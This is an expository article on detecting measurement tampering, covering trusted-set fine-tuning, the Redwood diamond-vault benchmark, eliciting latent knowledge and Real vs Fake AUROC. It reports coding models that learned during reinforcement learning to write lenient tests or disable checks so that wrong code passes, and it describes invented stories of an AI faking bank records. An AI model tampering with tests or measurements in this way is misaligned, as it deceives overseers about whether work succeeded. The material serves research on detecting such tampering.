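# Fine-tuning on a small trusted set when other labels may be tampered with

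## Measurements that can be faked and a small set of labels that can be trusted

Developers often train and judge AI systems on measurements. A measurement is a yes-or-no check meant to show whether a desired outcome occurred, such as whether software passes a test or whether a camera still shows an object in its place. Developers use measurements because they often can't check the outcome directly. Programmers can't run a function on every possible input, for instance, so they test it on a few. Measurement tampering means making the measurements come out positive without achieving the outcome, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty software passes it.

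One defence starts with a small set of examples where people know that the measurements match what really happened. Developers take an already trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on these examples alone. The model then scores new examples, and the developers hope that real successes will score higher than faked ones. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tried this as one of their simplest methods. They expected, but did not prove, that it would work if the new examples do not differ too much from the trusted ones and if the real outcome is easier to compute than the combined result of the measurements.

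The problem goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows about events that no camera shows. Their motivating example was tampered sensors. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built datasets for testing methods on a narrower version of that question.

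### A diamond in a vault

One of the Redwood datasets adapts a story from ARC's report. It consists of short programs in the programming language Python. Each program begins with a vault, which is a list containing one diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" carry out a few actions, which may put objects into the vault, take objects out, or replace the functions that other code uses to inspect it. Three checks then run on the result:

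- whether the shiniest object in the vault has a shine of 5, as a diamond does;
- whether the hardest object has a hardness of 5, again the diamond's value;
- whether the printed contents of the vault include the word "Diamond".

The outcome of interest is whether a diamond is in the list after both parties have acted. Here are three such programs in simplified form. The command `pop()` removes the last object in the list.

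```
# Program 1: real positive
vault = [Diamond()]
vault.append(ShinyGlass())     # protector adds a decoy at the end
vault.pop()                    # robber removes the glass

# Program 2: negative
vault = [Diamond()]
                               # protector does nothing
vault.pop()                    # robber removes the diamond

# Program 3: fake positive
vault = [Diamond()]
vault.insert(0, HardRock())    # protector puts a rock in front
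max_shine = lambda v: 5        # shine check now always gives 5
to_text = lambda v: "Diamond"  # printout now always names a diamond
vault.pop()                    # robber removes the diamond
```

| Program | Shine | Hardness | Printed contents | All positive? | Diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

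Program 3 defeats the checks in two ways. The hardness check still works as designed, but the rock left in the vault is as hard as a diamond. The other two checks no longer depend on the vault's contents, because the protector's code has replaced the functions behind them. Programs 1 and 3 therefore give the same three results, and only their text differs. The model gets the program's text as input, without the results.

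ARC had sketched a similar setup a year earlier in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). In that example, a diamond sits on a plate that reports weight while two cameras report colour. A robot can push objects of the right colour in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate.

### Real positives, fake positives and false positives

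Each example has an input *x*, here the text of the program, and several measurements *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, each equal to 1 or 0. The ground truth *y* is 1 if the desired outcome really occurred and 0 if it did not. The aggregate *A* is 1 if every measurement is 1, and 0 otherwise. An example with *A* = 1 is a real positive if *y* = 1 and a fake positive if *y* = 0.

With three checks, seven of the eight possible patterns of results give *A* = 0. Six of these mix positive and negative results, which is at least a visible sign that something odd has happened. If the protector in program 3 had only inserted the rock, only the hardness check would have been positive. The reverse mismatch, where the outcome occurs but some measurement is negative, is rare in this setting by design.

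"Fake positive" is easy to confuse with "false positive", the standard term for a negative example that a classifier labels positive. Whether an example is a fake positive depends only on its measurements and its ground truth, not on any model's score. If a tampering detector correctly gives program 3 a very low score, program 3 is a true negative for that detector but still a fake positive. Roger and colleagues avoided the usual terms for this reason.

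*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents, distinguishes ordinary false positives, where wrong code passes because the tests are incomplete, from passes that an agent obtains by illegitimate means such as changing the tests. The term "fake positive" covers both, because its definition doesn't depend on how the code passed.

### Coding models that can rewrite their tests

The vault programs are toy examples, and people wrote the tampering into them by hand. Coding models can now learn to tamper during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic reward reinforces whatever scored well. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on 992 programming problems of medium and high difficulty. Their prompts named the function that would test each solution, `run_tests()`, but didn't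 show its contents. A model could therefore write its own `run_tests()`, with assertions (lines that raise an error when a stated condition fails) so lenient that a wrong solution passed. The training environment then ran the model's version.

The reward was 0.5 points if the code compiled, plus 3 points if the solution passed *either* the proper tests *or* the check that the model had written. A wrong solution with a lenient test function thus earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct one. The model-written check is the measurement and the proper tests supply the ground truth, so in the vocabulary of the vault such a solution is a fake positive. Deng and colleagues use the label "hack" somewhat more broadly, to include correct solutions that come with a harmful test function, such as one that would accept a placeholder that always returns 0. Those are real positives by the definitions above,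 because the code works.

A small share of cheating examples in the training data can lead a model to cheat on most tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. They defined cheating as passing the test with a wrong answer to the puzzle, in other words, a fake positive. Six of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning did not learn to cheat. One of those six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also given preliminary training on worked examples, about 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. It then ended up cheating on 96.3 per cent of the puzzles, almost always by disabling the check in the test file.

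### Where trusted labels could come from

In a trusted set, every measurement matches the ground truth, and people have good reason to know that it does. An untrusted set has a wider range of examples and harder ones, and some of its measurements may reflect tampering, but nobody knows which. In the diamond dataset, the trusted programs use only simple actions, which the researchers chose so that the measurements never come out positive when the diamond is gone. The untrusted programs mix these with more elaborate actions like the ones in program 3. A trusted set includes failures as well as successes, but only plain failures, like program 2, that the measurements register correctly.

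Outside a toy dataset, people need to understand what the system did before they can trust a label. Roger and colleagues suggest that the order of training could supply trusted examples. Developers commonly train a system first to imitate human demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to raise its measured results. During imitation, the system's actions resemble ones that people know, so people can rule out tampering and use these examples as the trusted set. After reinforcement learning, the actions may be hard to follow, so those examples would form the untrusted set.

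Passing the measurements is no substitute for this kind of understanding. The worked examples in the arithmetic study came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and Khalifa and colleagues kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. Of the 15,599 examples they kept, 1.2 per cent, or close to 190, were fake positives. A developer who treated these examples as a trusted set would have taught the model that cheating counts as success.

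Having experts label a random sample of the untrusted set would not produce trusted labels, because that set is, by assumption, made up of cases that people do not understand well enough to judge. An expert's verdict is then one more measurement that skilled tampering would get past. Experts would catch clumsy fakes but mislabel convincing ones, so a model trained on their labels could learn to give high scores to whatever convinces experts. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, describes an extreme version in which a convincing simulation has replaced the camera's view of the world, so nothing looks suspicious to a human observer and no later investigation reveals that anything is wrong.

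It is unclear how often practical cases are that severe. In both coding studies, the researchers could check every answer against hidden tests or arithmetic, and a developer with such a check should use it. The restriction to a trusted set matters for tasks that have no such check.

One could also stage tampering and add those cases, correctly labelled, to the trusted set. Roger and colleagues give two reasons for not counting on this. People may be unable to stage a convincing fake while still understanding the situation well enough to know the truth. The label would also have to come from an additional measurement, such as human judgement, which may itself be open to deception. They concede that these reasons are weaker when only some of the measurements are wrong, but they left those cases out too, mostly for simplicity.

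### From a language model to a detector

A language model converts its input text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from these numbers. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Developers can fine-tune the model and the probe together, or freeze the model and train only the probe. Either way, each example gets a single score, and a high score should mean that the outcome really occurred.

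The trusted set cannot fully determine what that score will track. On every trusted example *A* and *y* have the same value, so a model that predicts "all the checks will come out positive" fits the labels exactly as well as one that predicts "the diamond is there". Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open how often training on correct labels gives the right result in practice.

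### Scoring a detector with Real vs Fake AUROC

To compare detectors, Roger and colleagues use a number that they call Real vs Fake AUROC: the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve shows how a classifier's hits and false alarms change as its threshold moves. One can compute the area without drawing the curve, by counting pairs:

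Real vs Fake AUROC = (pairs in which the real positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs of one real and one fake positive)

Counting a tie as one half amounts to breaking ties at random, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains. Suppose a detector gives three real positives the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake positives the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs:

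| | Fake positive at 0.6 | Fake positive at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real positive at 0.9 | real higher | real higher |
| Real positive at 0.7 | real higher | real higher |
| Real positive at 0.4 | fake higher | real higher |

The real positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the result is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the weakest real positive had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would have tied with the stronger fake, and the result would have been 5.5/6, or about 0.92. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank fakes above real successes.

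A model that predicts the aggregate perfectly also gets exactly 0.5. All five examples have *A* = 1, so it gives them all the same score and every pair is a tie. This is useful because such a model has learned nothing about the ground truth beyond what the measurements already show.

Including negatives would hide this failure. If we add eight plain negatives, like program 2, to the five examples above, the aggregate predictor has to separate three cases in which the diamond is there from ten in which it is not. Of the 30 pairs, it correctly ranks the 24 that involve a negative and ties on the six that involve a fake positive. Counting each tie as half, it scores (24 + 3)/30 = 0.9, so a model with no ability to detect tampering would look very good. The measurements alone already identify the negatives, so finding them is not evidence that a model can detect tampering.

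Roger and colleagues give a further reason, based on incentives. A system trained for positive measurements will tend to produce work that looks right, and the serious mistake is to accept such work when it is wrong. If working code fails a test and gets a low reward by mistake, this only gives the system a reason to write code that both works and looks right.

The AUROC also does not depend on how common fakes are, as long as the spread of scores within each group stays the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates the general point with 100 positive cases, compared first with 100 negative cases and then with 1,900. The AUROC is the same both times, but precision, the share of cases classified as positive that really are positive, changes. Researchers studying tampering can therefore add extra fakes to a test set to get a steadier estimate.

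Anyone using a detector still has to choose a score below which to discard or inspect an example, and the AUROC doesn't help with that choice. Roger and colleagues showed one way to make it without ground truth labels. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the positive examples and treated the lower curve as the fakes. On the diamond programs, this came close to their target of letting 5 per cent of fakes through. They warn that the method may be harder to apply to real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters of scores instead of one.

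## What fine-tuning on the trusted set does and what it leaves undecided

Fine-tuning on the trusted set is ordinary supervised learning. The model gets labelled examples, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions match the labels. Unusually, developers then want the detector to give fake positives a low score, even though every fake positive has *A* = 1 and a low score is, strictly speaking, a wrong prediction of the training target.

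### The training objective

For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues started from CodeGen, a pretrained language model for code, in a version with about 350 million weights. The researchers attached a new probe to the activations at the last position in the text, then trained model and probe together on 5,000 trusted programs, half of them positive. The objective is to

minimise over θ and φ: E[ BCE( *M*(*x*; θ, φ), *A* ) ], with (*x*, *m*) drawn from *T*.

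- *T* is the trusted set. Each example in it has an input *x* and measurements *m*, and E[…] is the average over these examples.
- θ stands for the weights of the language model, which begin at their pretrained values. φ stands for the weights of the new probe.
- *M*(*x*; θ, φ) is the probability that the model and probe together give to "all the measurements are positive". Call it *p*.
- *A* is the aggregate, 1 or 0, and serves as the label.
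- BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for putting probability on the wrong answer. It equals −ln *p* when *A* = 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when *A* = 0.

For a positive example, the penalty is about 0.11 at *p* = 0.9, 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 2.3 at *p* = 0.1. It approaches zero as *p* approaches 1.

After training, developers give the model the text of each untrusted example whose measurements were all positive and use *p* as the score. They do not train the model further.

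### Three versions of the method

"Fine-tuning on trusted data" can refer to three procedures. All use the same trusted labels, but they differ in what the model has learned beforehand and how much of the model may change.

Two of them start from a measurement predictor, a model that has already trained on the trusted and untrusted sets together. It has probes for the individual measurements and for the aggregate, and its loss combines the cross-entropy on all of these predictions. Tampered labels enter at this stage. The 20,000 untrusted diamond programs included about 2,000 fake positives, and training pushed the predicted aggregate towards 1 on each fake positive. The model may still rank real positives above fake ones if it predicts lower probabilities when the code does something strange, but its loss penalizes those lower predictions.

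| Version | Starting point | What changes during training on the trusted set |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-only fine-tuning | Pretrained model | The model and a new probe |
| Two-stage fine-tuning | Measurement predictor | The whole model |
| Probe retraining | Measurement predictor | A new probe only |

The formula above describes trusted-only fine-tuning. The model never trains on a tampered label, so it has nothing false to unlearn, but it also gets no training on the elaborate actions. If an untrusted program replaces the function that prints the vault's contents, the model must rely on its pretraining to work out the effect. Fine-tuning may even erase some of what the model learned in pretraining, because the loss on easy programs does not penalise forgetting how harder ones work.

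Two-stage fine-tuning could weaken any connection the predictor has formed between tampering and a positive label. The trusted set doesn't require this, though, because a model that predicts the aggregate correctly already gets every trusted example right. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the probe's raw score (the number that is converted to *p*) is *p* − *A*. On a positive example (*A* = 1), the slope is −0.5 for a fresh probe at *p* = 0.5 and −0.02 for a good predictor at *p* = 0.98, so the push to change is 25 times weaker for the good predictor.

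Roger and colleagues expected further training on trusted examples to leave a good predictor unchanged. To their surprise, on the diamond programs, fine-tuning on the trusted examples after the first stage of training worked slightly better than fine-tuning on them directly from the pretrained model. The first stage may have helped by teaching the model how the harder programs behave, so this comparison alone does not show that the second stage removed anything.

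Probe retraining freezes the predictor and fits a new probe to its activations. Freezing preserves anything the activations encode about the diamond. They must also encode the aggregate, because the model learned to predict it at the position where the new probe reads them, so the new probe may end up as a copy of the old one. A linear probe also cannot recover the truth if the activations encode it only non-linearly. Researchers who study misleading shortcuts use a similar procedure called last-layer retraining.

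Only two-stage fine-tuning and probe retraining can repair a model that has already learned from tampered labels. Trusted-only fine-tuning avoids the damage instead, so it requires a copy of the model from before it was trained on the tampered data. This matters for any comparison with backdoors, where the defender typically starts with a compromised model.

The baseline in ARC's report also builds on an existing predictor, here a hypothetical model that predicts what a camera will show. Christiano and colleagues would add a second output, the "reporter", which shares the model's computation and answers questions about what is going on. They would train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.

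### Why the loss cannot separate the truth from the aggregate

If a developer replaces each label *A* in the trusted set with the ground truth *y*, no label changes, because the two are equal on every trusted example. The loss is therefore the same for every possible model, and training with the same random seed produces exactly the same weights, whether the developer meant to teach the truth or the aggregate.

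A model that computes *y* and a model that computes *A* can therefore both reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero. If each gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on every trusted example, each has a loss of about 0.01. More trusted examples would not distinguish the two models, since *y* = *A* on those as well.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation complete spurious correlation, meaning that several concepts agree on all the labelled data but disagree on some of the data people will use the model on. The paper applies the definition to tampering, with the ground truth as the intended concept and the conjunction of the measurements as its rival. Much of the research on misleading cues deals with an easier situation, where the labelled data include some counterexamples. Here, a counterexample would be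 a fake positive with the correct label, 0. With even one in the data, predicting the truth would give a lower loss than predicting the conjunction.

In ARC's scenario, the training data may include tampering so clumsy that anyone can see it, and people label those cases correctly. These examples eliminate the rule "the camera shows a diamond" but not the rule "a person who saw this would conclude that the diamond is there", because clumsy tampering doesn't fool people. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that follows the second rule a human simulator, and one that reports what the model itself has worked out a direct translator. If the labellers make no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss, and the ARC researchers wrote that it was not obvious which one training would find.

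Friedl and colleagues give an example in which a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. Predicting whether the code works and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal during training, and the two give different answers only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper's impossibility theorem assumes that the training procedure does not favor any one of the models that perform optimally on the training data. Real training has an inductive bias, so it favors some of them over others.

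Errors in the trusted set also favor a model that predicts the aggregate over one that predicts the truth. If a single fake positive is labeled 1, the first model fits that label. The second, if it has 99 per cent confidence in the right answer, incurs a loss of 4.6 on that example, which adds about 0.0009 to its average loss over 5,000 examples. This disadvantage is small but grows with each such error. A second theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers the limiting case, in which the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Every system that performs optimally under all conditions then predicts the evaluator's verdict rather than the truth.

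### Three rules and eight stories

Besides the aggregate, some incidental feature may also happen to match the labels of the easy examples, since these tend to have more in common than being easy.

Another Redwood dataset contains stories written by OpenAI's GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a set sum by a deadline. The measurements are whether an auditor would find everything in order on the bank's website, in a call to the bank, and in the transaction records. The ground truth is whether the money is really in the account. Here are eight similar invented stories with a third feature, *w*, which is 1 if the wording is plain and 0 if it is technical.

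| | Story | Set | Checks all positive (*A*) | Money there (*y*) | Plain wording (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sells lemonade and reaches the target | trusted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Repairs bicycles and reaches the target | trusted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Designs an intricate trading scheme and loses money | trusted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Develops an obscure chemical that nobody buys | trusted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
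| 5 | Licenses a new battery design | untrusted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Earns rewards for finding security flaws | untrusted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Fakes the website, the call and the records | untrusted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Does the same by more sophisticated means | untrusted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns on the right are identical for stories 1 to 4, so a model could fit the trusted labels perfectly by following any of them. Stories 5 to 8 give two real positives and two fake ones, which makes four pairs to compare:

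| Rule | Errors on trusted stories | Scores of real positives (5, 6) | Scores of fake positives (7, 8) | Real vs Fake AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (*y*) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Aggregate (*A*) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | (½ × 4)/4 = 0.5 |
| Plain wording (*w*) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | (½ × 2)/4 = 0.25 |

The wording rule does worse than chance because the real successes in the untrusted set happen to be technical while one of the fakes is plain. If story 5 were plain and story 7 technical, the same rule would score 0.75 and look like a moderately good tampering detector, although it has nothing to do with money. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the truth.

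A trained model may combine several rules, and some combinations lower the AUROC more than others. If a model's score is the average of the truth and the aggregate, both real positives get 1 and both fakes get 0.5. The ranking is still perfect because the aggregate adds the same amount to every score. An incidental feature can worsen the ranking. If the score is 30 per cent truth and 70 per cent plain wording, the real positives get 0.3 each while the fakes get 0.7 and 0, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

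Plain wording alone could not have fitted the trusted labels in the Redwood dataset. GPT-4 was told to write all the trusted stories in simple English, failures as well as successes, so a model that relied only on wording would have got the failures wrong. A feature becomes a rival only if it varies with the label inside the trusted set. Some such feature may still have played a part, since probes trained on the trusted stories had AUROCs clearly below 0.5. Roger and colleagues inferred that something which distinguishes real from fake positives runs opposite to the natural generalisation from the trusted set, but they did not identify it.

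### What decides which rule a model learns

When several rules fit the labels equally well, which one the model learns depends on the learner's inductive bias, the model that training starts from, and which trusted examples the developer has. Whether the truth is easier to compute than the aggregate is part of inductive bias. Experiments on language show how much the starting model and the trusted examples can matter, because researchers can deliberately build ambiguous training data and then test which rule a model adopted.

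*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, on tasks where two features fitted the labels equally well. Twelve of the versions came from pretraining on four different amounts of text. In each task, one feature was on the surface, such as which words occur, and the other was linguistic, such as the grammatical form of a word. The models represented both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but they began to favour the linguistic one when generalising only after more than a billion words. Even then, the result varied a good deal between pairs of features.

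This gap between representing a feature and using it is worrying for tampering detection. A model may well encode the fact that the diamond is gone, but fine-tuning on the trusted set may produce a detector that doesn't use that information.

Training before the ambiguous stage can also have a lasting effect, though perhaps a small one. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, studied how verbs agree with nouns. In most English sentences the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun, so either rule fits. A sentence like "The dogs near the cat sleep" fits only the first rule. The researchers first trained some small language models on text that contained such sentences and others on text that didn't, then trained all of them further on English text without any.

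On a test where chance is 50 per cent, models given the earlier evidence in English scored 61.5 per cent, while models without it scored 56.0 per cent. When the earlier evidence was in Japanese, the difference was only half a percentage point. Even with English in both stages, the transfer failed when the researchers gave the same words different internal codes in each stage. By analogy, a model whose pretraining text included many faked results might lean towards the truth when fine-tuned on trusted data, but this would be unreliable if the new fakes looked unlike the earlier ones.

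In a tampering experiment, Roger and colleagues found that the starting model affected what later training taught. They made a version of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Using a method other than trusted-set fine-tuning, they trained models to recognise such evidence, hoping the models would also detect tampering that leaves none. A probe on the measurement predictor failed, and fine-tuning the whole predictor did about as badly. Some variants of a model that had not first learned to predict measurements did much better, with AUROCs of 0.9 to 0.95. Their explanation is that learning to predict the measurements had made the model track whether the auditor would notice anything, and the later training relied on that information.

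The choice of trusted examples can eliminate an incidental rule. If the table above included one plainly worded failure, for example, the wording rule would be wrong on the trusted set. The choice may also change which rule training favours without eliminating any. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports experiments in which models could either learn an abstract rule or memorise which role each token, or word-like unit, plays. The researchers then tested the models with the roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fully biased data failed the test. Models with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias, probably because memorising many separate associations is harder than learning one rule.

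Variety in the trusted set is useful because it may make the model less likely to learn the aggregate, but it cannot make the aggregate wrong on any trusted example.

### Why held-out trusted data cannot reveal the rule

Testing a classifier on examples kept out of training, as developers usually do, cannot distinguish a model that learned the truth from one that learned the aggregate, for the same reason that the loss cannot. The held-out trusted examples also have *y* = *A*, so both models can score 100 per cent. More held-out examples of the same kind would only make both scores more precise.

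*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical prediction and genomics, the same training procedure could return many models that did equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behaved very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that training minimises error on data from one distribution, so by definition it does not determine performance on another. Arbitrary details such as the random seed can then determine that performance.

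Little theory exists to guide the choice of method. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), matching an architecture or training method to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error. Trial and error requires a way to tell which attempts worked, and trusted data alone do not provide one.

Correct labels from the untrusted set would, and it would not take many. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives a number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to pick the best of *N* candidate models with probability at least 1 − δ:

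*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the gap in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. In the diamond training data, fake positives made up 10 per cent of the untrusted programs and real positives 40 per cent, so the aggregate is wrong on one in five of the positives. With two candidates, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 220 labels. That figure allows for both candidates making errors. If one candidate is always correct, a single fake positive is enough to rule out the other, and a random sample of 14 positives has a more than 95 per cent chance of including one.

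But people cannot reliably label even 14 cases that they do not understand. Without labels, a developer can still look at the distribution of scores. If nearly all the untrusted positives score close to 1, the model has probably learned the aggregate. If many score low, it has not learned the aggregate perfectly, but the low scores could have several causes. In the eight stories, the truth rule rejects two of the four untrusted positives and the wording rule rejects three. Without knowing where the money is, nobody could tell which rule's rejections were correct.

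## When the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurement

A model that computes the truth and a model that computes the combined measurement have the same loss on the trusted set, so something other than the labels has to favour the truth. Roger and colleagues expected fine-tuning to work when the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurement. Training tends to find an easy rule before a hard one, and a model that has learned the truth already fits the trusted labels, so training on them doesn't push it to learn anything more. They did not define "easier", but we can deduce when the truth could be the easier rule.

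### The aggregate as the truth plus tampering

In the vault programs, a check can come out positive because the diamond is there or because something has fooled that check. Let *t*ᵢ be 1 if something would make check *i* positive even without a diamond, and 0 otherwise. Each measurement is then

*m*ᵢ = *y* OR *t*ᵢ

and the aggregate, which needs all *k* measurements to be positive, is

*A* = (*y* OR *t*₁) AND (*y* OR *t*₂) AND … AND (*y* OR *t*ₖ).

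If *y* = 1, every bracket is 1 and so is *A*. If *y* = 0, each bracket reduces to its *t*ᵢ, and *A* is 1 only if all of them are. A shorter formula covers both cases:

*A* = *y* OR (*t*₁ AND *t*₂ AND … AND *t*ₖ).

In program 3, the diamond is gone but all three tampering terms are 1, so *A* is 1. With the rock alone, only one term would be 1, and *A* would be 0.

Nobody has tampered with the trusted examples, so every *t*ᵢ is 0 and the formula reduces to *A* = *y*. A learner's bias toward simple rules therefore favors a model that omits the tampering terms, and such a model computes the truth.

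Leaving the tampering terms out is easier than removing them. A model fine-tuned only on trusted data may never learn them, whereas a measurement predictor probably has them already. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If a tampering clue is 0 on every trusted example, the slope for its weight is also 0, so the weight shrinks only through something other than the loss, such as weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

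A model can also compute the aggregate with either formula. If it uses the short one, it computes the aggregate directly from the truth, and joint tampering is a separate branch that could be removed without harm. If it uses the long one, it computes each measurement first and then combines them, so trusted and tampered examples share the same final step. Roger and colleagues diagrammed both circuits and presented the second as a case where exclusion fine-tuning, another of their methods, would fail.

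The OR model is a simplification, because in some of the untrusted stories another party interferes to make the AI's success look like failure, so *y* is 1 while a measurement is 0. The truth and a tampering term can also both be 1, when the diamond is safe but a check would have been positive anyway. Roger and colleagues kept such programs in the diamond training data but left them out of the validation set. A diamond detector should score these programs high and a tampering detector should score them low, and either detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

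### A simplicity prior in bits

One way to make "simple" precise is to count the bits it takes to write a rule down and give a rule of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rule for *y* takes 20 bits and each tampering term adds 4. With three checks, the rule for *A* takes 20 + 3 × 4 = 32 bits. The odds for *y* over *A* are then 2¹² to 1, or 4,096 to 1. The 20 bits cancel out, so the odds depend only on the number of checks and the cost of each term:

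| Checks | Extra bits for *A* | Odds for *y* over *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 5 | 20 | about 1 million to 1 |

Trusted examples leave these odds unchanged, however many there are.

Adding checks raises the odds only if each check has to be fooled in a different way. One of the elaborate actions in the diamond dataset replaces the whole vault with a fake that looks like a vault with a diamond in it. If that were the only form of tampering, all three terms would be the same, so the rule for *A* would need only one of them and the odds would fall back to 16 to 1.

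A few labelling errors can erase the advantage. Suppose that each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The label of a fake positive wrongly included in the trusted set is then 99 times as likely under *A* as under *y*. Two such errors multiply the odds for *A* by 99² = 9,801, which turns odds of 4,096 to 1 for the truth into about 2.4 to 1 against it.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, does not work by comparing written-out rules in this way, so the odds do not predict what a real model will do.

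### When the checks are cheaper than the truth

The derivation treats the truth as an ingredient of every measurement. That is plausible for the vault, since someone who wants to predict what the checks will print has to keep track of what is in the list. It is less plausible for software tests. Here is a function that should return the absolute value of a number:

```
def absolute(x):
    if x < 0:
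        return x       # wrong: should return -x
    return x

# Test 1: absolute(3) == 3
# Test 2: absolute(0) == 0
```

Both tests pass, although the function is wrong for every negative number. To predict the test results, a model needs to follow only the last line of the function. To judge whether the function is correct, it also has to consider inputs that no test covers. Correct code passes every possible test, so here the truth is the longer conjunction:

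*y* = *A* AND (the function passes every test that nobody wrote).

In another Redwood dataset of this form, each input contains a problem description, a function and five to ten tests, and the ground truth is whether the function is correct. Roger and colleagues thought it quite plausible that a model would predict the test results by checking only the lines each test runs, without working out whether the function is correct, and they listed this as a limitation of the dataset.

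Suppose, again with invented numbers, that judging correctness takes 30 bits and following one test takes 5. For three tests, *A* takes 15 bits, which is 15 fewer than judging correctness, so the odds are 2¹⁵ to 1 (32,768 to 1) against the truth.

A single test is even easier to compute. The trusted functions in this dataset have at most four lines, and Roger and colleagues removed the short functions that were wrong but passed some tests. Every wrong function left in the trusted set therefore fails every test, so a model could fit all the trusted labels by predicting only the first test. That model could not tell real positives from fake ones, because both pass the first test. The truth therefore has to be easier to compute than each individual measurement, not only the aggregate. This is guaranteed in the OR model, because each *m*ᵢ contains *y*, but not for software tests.

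A model might still be able to judge correctness with little computation. For example, one that has seen thousands of correct sorting functions could perhaps recognise another without tracing any test. Roger and colleagues tried to build all their datasets so that predicting the measurements would require computing the truth first, but they knew of no simple way to confirm that they had succeeded.

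### What a measurement predictor makes easy

How hard a rule is to learn also depends on what the model already computes. If the model has been trained to predict the measurements, a new probe can copy the old one with almost no further learning, even if the truth would have been the simpler rule for a model starting from scratch. The combined measurement doesn't have this advantage in a model that has only had ordinary pretraining.

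How much a head start matters depends on how fine-tuning proceeds. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind of network in which each input has its own chain of weights. It describes a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, and an intermediate regime with some of both. That regime depends on how large the initial weights are in one layer relative to another. A developer could therefore change which rule is easier without changing the trusted examples, though results for such simple networks may not carry over to language models.

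### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues asked in 2021 whether some preference for simple or fast rules could select an honest reporter. In their test case, the predictor's knowledge is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. People also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

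The direct translator searches the points in space, finds the diamond and reports which of the person's categories fits. The human simulator uses only what a person would see (the planned actions and the predicted video) and works out what that person would conclude.

**Penalising complexity.** A complexity penalty seems to favour the direct translator only up to some size of predictor, beyond which simulating a person is the simpler rule. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, but its size does not depend on the predictor. The direct translator needs only the links between human concepts and the predictor's variables, and just a few of them for a single question, but the length of those links depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it uses atoms or fields, even a rule for counting the people in a room could be very long.

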